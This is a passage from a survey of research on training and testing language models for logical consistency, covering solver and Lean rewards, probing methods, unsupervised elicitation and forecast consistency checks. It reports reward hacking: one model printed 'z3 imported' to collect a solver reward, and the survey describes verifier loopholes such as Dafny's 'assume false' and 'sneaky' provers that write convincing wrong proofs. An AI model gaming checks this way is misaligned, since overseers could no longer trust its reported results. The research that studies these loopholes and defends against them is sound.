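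In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) avoid that outcome by combining the rules with labels. If a label says that an albatross is a bird, the loss counts only the case where both statements are true. That case has probability 0.54 and a loss of 0.62, and training can reduce the loss only by raising the probability of one or both statements. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". Adding up every row of a truth table would take too long for rules with many statements, so a program first compiles each rule into a more compact calculation. In their main experiment, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

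This loss can penalize probabilities that are already coherent. Suppose a model doesn't know whether an animal is a bird, and gives both "is a bird" and "has wings" probability 0.5. These probabilities are coherent, since the animal might have wings exactly if it is a bird. But the semantic loss treats the statements as independent, so it gives a bird without wings probability 0.25, which results in a loss of 0.29. Training then pushes the model towards certainty on at least one statement, even though it has no new information about the animal. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

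They tested the method on BeliefBank, the set of simple statements about animals and plants from the solver experiments. The model was again Macaw, trained on facts about seven entities and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. In the hardest version, the researchers withheld from training every fact that appeared only as the conclusion of a rule, so Macaw had to infer those facts from the rules and the remaining facts. They compared the method with ConCoRD, which leaves Macaw unchanged and corrects its answers with a solver.

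| Version of Macaw | F1 on test facts | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 83% |
| Original, corrected by a solver | 91% | 91% |
| Ordinary training, conclusions withheld | 3% | 72% |
| Semantic loss, conclusions withheld | 96% | 99% |
| Ordinary training on 75% of the facts | 97% | 98% |
| Semantic loss on 75% of the facts | 95% | 98% |

The model trained with rules did well on entities it had not seen in training and outperformed the solver. Its advantage over the model with ordinary training is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of the facts are false statements, such as "an albatross is a flower", and the ordinary model failed by learning to call almost everything false. The rules also gave the model trained with them extra information about the withheld facts. For example, if an albatross is a bird, the rule that birds can fly works as a label for "an albatross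 can fly". The advantage disappeared when ordinary training included 75% of the facts.

The results depended heavily on which rules the model trained on. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, training on implications alone raised F1, a measure of accuracy, from 27% to 98%. But its consistency on negations, the share of statements for which it gave opposite answers to the statement and its negation, fell from 34% to 1%, so it almost always gave the same answer to both. Training on implications and negations together gave an F1 of 75% and raised consistency on negations to 82%.

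Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether properties of a class carried over to its members. They trained Llama 2 on properties of six broad entities, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 21% to 72%, though the original model reached 47% when given a few examples in the prompt. Consistency with implications rose from 41% to 80%, but consistency with the reversed form of the rules (if something can't fly, it isn't a bird) fell from 84% to 59%. The BeliefBank models trained on implications were also tested, without further training, on EntailmentBank, whose rules combine several premises, and were more consistent than the original model.

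### Teaching a model to use a solver

A model can also learn to translate a question into logic and pass it to a solver. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains models to do this on puzzles that list conditions and ask whether all of them can hold at once. The model writes a short program that calls a solver such as Z3, then reads the output and answers yes or no. It learns first from 1,260 worked examples, then by reinforcement learning with four rewards on 1,575 puzzles.

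| What earns the reward | Amount | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the required format | 0.1 | A fixed program |
| The last solver program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 | A fixed program |
| The answer is correct | 1, or slightly below −1 if wrong | A label |
| The model's formula is equivalent to the puzzle's | 1 | Z3, using a correct formula supplied with the puzzle |

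Answering "I don't know" earns nothing for correctness, which is slightly better on average than guessing between yes and no.

Two formulas can pass the equivalence test even if they are written differently. One puzzle about whether three scientists' experiments succeed has four conditions: Clara's succeeds or Anna's fails; Clara's succeeds or Ben's fails; Clara's fails or Ben's fails; Clara's succeeds or Ben's succeeds. The model left out the first condition and still received the full reward, because the second and fourth together imply that Clara's experiment succeeds, which makes the first true. Z3 confirms the equivalence by searching for a case where one formula is true and the other false, and finding none.

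Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind rose from 14.1% to 70.0% after training on the worked examples, and to 97.2% after reinforcement learning. The original accuracy was low mostly because of formatting, since a program could read fewer than 20% of the original model's answers. ReTool, a more informative baseline, reached 83.5%. It also lets the model run programs during training, but it doesn't encourage the model to use solvers and doesn't reward equivalent formulas. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 93.0% without this training.

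The model also improved on other puzzles, but barely on mathematics. On Enigmata, a varied collection that includes sudoku and code-breaking, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% for ReTool and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, it got 212 of 240 attempts right, up from 208.

When Sun and Meel removed the equivalence reward, the model sometimes submitted a program that loaded Z3, printed "z3 imported" and did nothing else. This earned the reward for a working solver program. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of formulas equivalent to the correct ones fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. The model was apparently getting some answers right from wrong formulas, which is easy when the only possible answers are yes and no. The rewards that needed no label checked only that the output ran or had the right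 form. Only the equivalence reward tested the model's translation, and it needed a correct translation to compare against, which the puzzles have only because their creators translated them from formulas into English.

### Lean as one reward among several

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model argue, for each problem, that a statement follows from some premises, then that its negation follows, and then that neither does. The first two arguments can each include a Lean proof. The model then answers true, false or unknown.

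Labels determine whether the final answer is right and whether the model correctly endorsed or rejected each argument. Lean checks whether the proofs are valid. The model gets a further reward when its verdict on each argument agrees with its final answer and, for the first two arguments, with whether Lean accepted the proof. Training applies each argument's rewards only to that argument's text, so a good proof can become more likely even if the final answer was wrong.

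Lean can't check the answer "unknown", because a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed, and another might have succeeded. Training therefore relies on labels for questions with that answer.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across six tests of logical reasoning rose from 90.00% to 96.53%. The best competing method, which also uses a theorem prover's verdicts as rewards, reached 94.70%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 76.70% to 90.44%, while the best competing method for that model reached 84.06%.

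| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, problems in ordinary English | 80.70% |
| Untrained, problems already translated into Lean | 90.00% |
| Translation and training with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translation and training with rewards for the final answer and format | 92.70% |
| The same, plus separate rewards for each argument | 93.67% |
| Translation and repair of rejected proofs, without the training | 92.64% |
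| All of these except the random rewards | 96.53% |

Giving the model a formal version of the problem produced the largest gain, before any training. Training with random rewards then produced about 72% as much further gain as training with rewards for correct answers, so most of that further gain had little to do with which answers were right. The separate rewards for each argument, which include Lean's verdicts, added only 0.97 percentage points, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Lean contributed more after training, when the model used Lean's error messages to repair rejected proofs.

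The separate rewards helped only when each was applied to the text of its own argument. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues swapped the rewards for the arguments for and against the statement, accuracy fell to 72.75%. When they applied each argument's reward to the whole response, accuracy was 90.76%, which is lower than without those rewards.

The system may also be less accurate on ordinary questions than it was in these tests. The researchers kept a test question only if Lean accepted its translation. If the answer was true or false, they also required a proof that Lean accepted. This removed many of the questions that a formal checker can't handle.

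### Training on proofs in Lean

In mathematics the proof itself can be the goal, so the main reward can be based on whether Lean accepts it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned this way. It adapted the method of AlphaZero, an earlier system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A proof in Lean resembles a one-player game in which each move changes what remains to be proved. In a proof that the square of an even number n is even, for example, the first move might replace n with 2k. Lean would then report that the remaining task is to show that 4k² is even.

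AlphaProof's neural network suggests proof steps and estimates how promising each partial proof is, and a search explores the best ones. When the search finds a complete proof, Lean confirms it and the network trains on it. The improved network can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become new training examples. Training this way needs many problems but no worked solutions. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem.

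Many of the translations were wrong, but that did little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving. For the test on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, since an error could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. For difficult problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before trying the original again, which could take days.

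*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a more recent method for training a language model to write whole proofs. The model tries to prove a large set of statements, Lean filters out the failed proofs, and the model trains on the rest. This process is then repeated. It resembles transcript learning, except that the model produces its own examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes a new proof for half of the inputs and corrects a failed proof for the other half. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on about 46,000 inputs and the 32-billion-parameter version on about 67,000, each in a single pass.

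The same approach can train models to write programs along with proofs that they work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training on automatically checkable results is now the dominant way to improve models after their initial training, but researchers have done much less with program verifiers. A program verifier checks whether code meets a specification, and a model may be able to pass without solving the task. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, writing "assume false" makes every later claim provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. A model could also weaken the specification until a useless program satisfies it. To catch such tricks, the paper adds an audit of the submitted program that overrides the verifier when the two disagree.

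Lean has similar loopholes, including a command that leaves a gap in a proof and another that adds new axioms. Training programs have to reject proofs that use them, because otherwise the model would learn to assume theorems instead of proving them.

### The cost of making answers checkable

Training a model to give checkable answers can make the answers less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.8% to between 98.6% and 98.9%. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI found a much larger tax when they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. It solved about 60% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

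One experiment used a prover–verifier game. A prover writes solutions that are meant to be right and convincing, and in a second, "sneaky" role it writes wrong solutions that are meant to be just as convincing. The verifier learns to tell them apart. Unlike the checkers in the other experiments, this verifier is a trained language model, so no theorem guarantees that it will reject every wrong solution.

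Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, suggest training two separate models. The first, a language model called the solver, learns only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer or if it writes an unusually convincing argument for a wrong answer.

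| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. Part of the improvement may have come simply from starting with a solution that another model had already worked out, since the prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution immediately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that giving the prover space to reason first might also have reduced the tax. Annotated transcript learning similarly let a model computing greatest common divisors write intermediate steps that the checker never saw.

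Kim and Lee prove that if their game reaches an equilibrium, where no model can do better by changing its behaviour, the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real training may stop far from equilibrium. In the experiment, the sneaky translator still found convincing wrong solutions in the second round, though this took more training than in the first. Kim and Lee also noticed that the honest translations became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

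## Experiments in which consistency is the only training signal

A program can check that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, but many questions have neither a program to check the answer nor a label. *Learning and logic*, a note on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, reduces the problem to a simple case. Suppose a short program f takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1, but would take far too long to run. Given x, we want a y for which f(x, y) = 1. The goal is precise, but we can't reward a model for reaching it because we can't run f. We could train on easier programs and hope that the skill carries over, but we couldn't tell whether it had.

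The note proposes training on contradictions instead. One model, P, gives probabilities to logical sentences, and a second model, A, looks for conflicts among them. A fixed program accepts four kinds of conflict:

- P's probability for a sentence differs from the sum of its probabilities for "this sentence and Q" and "this sentence and not Q".
- Adding one instance of a general statement to the statement itself changes its probability.
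- Two obviously equivalent sentences have different probabilities.
- A fact that someone has observed has a probability below 1.

For each conflict, P receives a penalty and A receives a reward. If P passed every possible test of these kinds, its probabilities would be coherent and would fit the observations. The tests also apply to long calculations. If P's probabilities are right for the individual steps but wrong for the result, A can search for the point where they become inconsistent.

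In practice P would never pass every test, so training would make it coherent only on the kinds of questions that A asks, which may have nothing to do with f. The Arbital note calls the scheme useless unless someone solves this problem, and offers no principled solution. It also raises the concern that the fixed program recognizes too few kinds of conflict. Human judges would recognize more, but then A would earn rewards for misleading them.

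### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried a much simpler consistency test on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the model unchanged and examines its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activations for each. They subtract the average activations of all "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word is no longer the most obvious difference. A probe, a small formula with adjustable weights, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true.

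If the probe gives the "Yes" text probability p and the "No" text probability q, the loss for that question is

(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1. Alone, it would let the probe answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero when p is 1 and q is 0, but also when p is 0 and q is 1, so it doesn't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation with the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without labels.

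Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe was still right 83.8% of the time. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this result comes from a single model.

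### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy this loss equally well. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with h equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text probability h and the "No" text probability 1 − h. The first term is then

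(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.

The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum for any h. With 1,000 questions, a probe with zero loss exists for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers.

This is a mathematical version of the isolation objection to coherentism. A real probe is too simple to represent most irrelevant features, so the argument doesn't prove that the search will find one. The result depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding prominent distractions.

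In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead contained a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

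In a subtler experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her answer to the new question. Almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two gave the same answers more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. Most of the original success probably came from comparing pairs of texts, and little of it from the consistency term.

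Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would pass a consistency test, so people could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting internet text is easier for a model that represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be consistent. Adding more consistency rules wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

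### Labels that a model finds predictable

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined a logical check with a second source of information, the model's own expectations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of claims as true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for labels with a high value of

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

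where α is a fixed weight, usually 50.

A fixed program counts the contradictions using only simple rules. For example, two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. To measure mutual predictability, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability to the remaining claim's label, repeating this for each claim. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

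Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule requires the two claims in each pair to have opposite labels. Labels that favour honesty and correct code meet this requirement, but so do labels that favour lying and cheating. The only basis for choosing between the two sets is the model's probabilities, which are higher for the first.

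The search works as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every permitted combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually declines. A fall of 5 has a 61% chance of surviving at first, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps.

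Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of contrast-consistent search and of training on external labels.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
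| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | not tested | 80.5% |

The outside labels were correct answers except on Alpaca, where they were individual people's judgments. People were only 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the model already had an ability that it couldn't have learned from human labels.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. An earlier version of the Anthropic paper used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that assistant won 60% of direct comparisons with the human-supervised one. In both versions, another of the company's reward models scored the responses.

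The method failed when the researchers chose a standard that the model had no reason to expect. They counted poems that mention the sun as better than other poems, but asked the model only which poem was better, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. A preference for the sun is consistent, but so are countless other preferences, and nothing in the model favored this one.

The logical check mattered mainly because it kept the search from giving every claim the same label, a pattern that is easy to predict. Without the check, this happened almost always on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability more important than the logical check.

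Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for this in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They study methods that prefer answers a model finds jointly likely, and argue that the supervision was already in the model from its original training on text. They prove that when such a preference supplements a limited number of labels, the guaranteed accuracy is highest if the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. The guarantee is weaker where the original training taught the model a misconception.

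Simpler methods do nearly as well on these tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took the model's first guesses, removed the contradictions and trained on what was left. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this almost matched training on a small set of correct labels. With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing or collapsed.

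Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing internal coherence maximization. With the original settings, the share of correct labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Part of the TruthfulQA result may come from leaked labels, because the consistency rule there used the correct answers to decide which claims must share a label. For one question about European cities, the rule required several contradictory answers to be all true or all false, which reveals that they are all false because they can't all be true.

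### Three conditions that ordinary tests leave out

The standard tests are unusually favourable to these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In these tests, some other feature is more prominent than truth, nearly all the examples have the same label, or some questions have no right answer. They tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods, including one that is similar to internal coherence maximization but needs less compute, and that feeds the model's labels from one round into the next.

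The researchers created a prominent feature by adding a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from politicians and other public figures by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

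Unbalanced examples matter for safety because a person trying to detect malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained without labels exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labeled number comparisons, an easy and unrelated task, reached 87% on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% on an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, contrast-consistent search did at least as well as usual even when every training example was wrong.

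The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no right answer and so should have received intermediate scores. Every method scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics.

They also combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes into ensembles, hoping that enough of the probes would track truth. Some ensembles weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest, and others by its success on the easy labelled task. Ensembles of probes from principal component analysis were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more than politics when the prompt specified accuracy. No ensemble did well on all three challenges, and neither did a single probe trained on both the consistency loss and the easy labels. People would use these methods where they have no labels, so they might not notice a failure until it caused harm.

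### Training against a betting adversary

In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported experiments that resemble the game in the Arbital note. A model outputs probabilities, an adversary bets against them, and training penalizes the model for the adversary's guaranteed profit. The study is small-scale and has one author. It used models of at most 7 billion parameters and sentences built from templates.

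A theorem in the study shows why ordinary training on text leaves such profits available. Suppose two people write equal amounts of text. One always asserts a claim and writes 80% of the formal text, while the other always denies it and writes 80% of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim probability 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one. Its probabilities are coherent within each style, but a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.2 in the informal style and sell one for 0.8 in the formal style. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, and the bettor keeps 0.6. A larger model or more text wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

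Dragonevskiy points out that the style of a user's question is no evidence about the answer, and so doesn't justify a different one, though he accepts that style is evidence about who is writing. Training to predict text never compares one claim across two styles, so something else has to make that comparison.

In the main experiments, the adversary bet on conflicts between a statement and its negation, and between answers to the same question in Russian and English formats. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also trained on facts with known answers, so consistency was never the only training signal.

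| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Profit from negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and betting (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, betting and calibration (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

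Without the calibration term, two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the facts. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search would penalize the probabilities of 0.5 but not the unfounded extreme ones.

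The calibration term is the squared error of the model's probabilities on statements whose truth is known. With it, eight of ten runs met the study's standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. This experiment also gave the betting penalty less weight and kept the best of several saved versions of each model. Four runs with the original weight also did well, so the improvement probably came from the calibration term. Without the betting penalty, the calibration term reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit across formats. The betting penalty was therefore responsible for the improvement across formats, while the truth labels accounted for part of the improvement on negations.

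Low profit can also be a sign of overconfidence. As released, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was nearly coherent within each format, but it gave most statements a probability close to 0 or 1. When Dragonevskiy trained this model with the betting and calibration terms, one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs with adjusted settings did not collapse.

The adversary in these experiments calculated its best bet exactly. In another experiment, a small neural network learned to find profitable bets in a set of four genuine bets and four decoys, and the share of its budget that it placed on genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%. This is a modest step towards the adversary in the Arbital note, which has to choose its own questions.

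### Rewarding the most common answer

Another way to train without labels is to ask the model the same question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. Because this majority vote only compares answers to a single question, it always accepts an error that the model makes every time. A logical check can find a contradiction between different statements even if the model answers each question the same way every time. Voting is easier to apply, though, because a program only has to compare final answers and nobody has to write logical rules.

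Voting often produces much of the improvement that correct labels would, even though it only rewards what the model already tends to answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how training combines many questions into each update. The vote gives the same rewards as a label whenever the majority answer is right. Wrong majority answers push the model in wrong directions, but these directions may have little in common from one question to the next. A hundred pushes of equal size add up to 100 times the size of one if they all point the same way, but only to about 10 times if their directions are unrelated.

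Wilson and colleagues measured the training updates in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct labels. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

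They then corrupted the correct labels. The similarity in the table is 1 if the average update points in the same direction as it does with correct labels, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Similarity to training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
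| Labels, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Labels, with random errors | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Labels, with errors that depend on answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Labels, with errors that depend on answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors do little harm because they shrink the average update without changing its direction. If each reward r is 0 or 1 and is reversed with probability ε, its average value becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Training subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ε and leaves the original signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards reversed, the average update is 40% as large. Errors that depend on length add up because they push the model the same way on every question.

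Even so, correct labels did better over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps and tested it on MATH-500, taking the majority of 64 answers to each problem. Training with voting raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, and training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps had slightly more in common than chance would explain, though the researchers don't claim that this accounts for the whole gap. They trained only one model, and only briefly. They expect voting to do worst where many errors have a common source, such as a popular misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate.

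When consistency is the only training signal, majority voting can entrench mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Rewarding answers that match a wrong majority makes that majority larger, so the next vote is more likely to go the same way.

The usual scoring formula can strengthen this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when very few or nearly all of the answers match the most common one. If the most common answer appears only 4 times out of 32, each of those four answers scores about +2.6, although such a weak lead is poor evidence that the answer is right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this problem. If 31 of the 32 answers agree, the remaining one scores about −5.6, even if it is the only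 correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this penalty grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%, which discourages the model from trying other answers.

Yan and colleagues withhold the reward when agreement is weak, and penalize answers that are both rare and uncertain. They compared this method with plain voting by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and testing it on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to a peak of 14.5% and then fell with plain voting, but reached 41.6% with their method. The two methods did about equally well on some of the other tests.

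In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) derives this outcome from a theoretical model of training in which voting is the only signal of correctness. A model that answered "7" to every question would win every vote, but a logical check would catch it once two questions had answers that must differ. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer and a proof to decide whether that answer is right.

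## Measurements of how consistent existing models are

A logical check can find errors in a model even on questions that nobody can answer yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so its true chance of surviving must be at least as high as its true chance of winning. If the model gives Argentina only a 40% chance of surviving, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, no matter who wins.

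The contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. Because the forecasts are 10 percentage points out of order, at least one must be off by 5 points or more. The check doesn't show which one, and both may be off by much more.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one. Forecasts of 1% and 2% would pass, and so would forecasts of 90% and 95% on the same two questions. A check also covers only the questions asked and the relations tested. Fluri and colleagues point out that, as in software testing, finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none.

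### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues started with chess because programs already play it better than any person. People can't reliably grade a single evaluation by such a program, but they can recognize pairs of positions that must be worth the same. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, the program they tested most, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

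| Change that shouldn't matter | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

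Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that, by its own estimate, reduced the chance to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions that provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions is little protection against someone who is looking for failures.

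The same researchers tested two OpenAI language models on forecasting questions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2, which happens, for example, when the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.25. They also tried telling the models to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
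|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can move only one way, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new instructions helped with the problem they addressed but not with the others. The increase on Bayes' rule may be chance, since it is only 5 more violations in 51 sets of questions. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The rates for this check are high partly because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

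In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. For 78 suspects, or 5%, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. People disagree about who should get bail, so any one decision may have no correct label, but few people would defend both decisions together.

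### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether a forecaster's inconsistency predicts how accurate it will be. They wrote ten checks and applied them to eight models, with and without written reasoning, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. The events happened after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the researchers could also measure accuracy.

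The table gives the correlation between violations and squared error for six of the checks. A correlation near 1 means the less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
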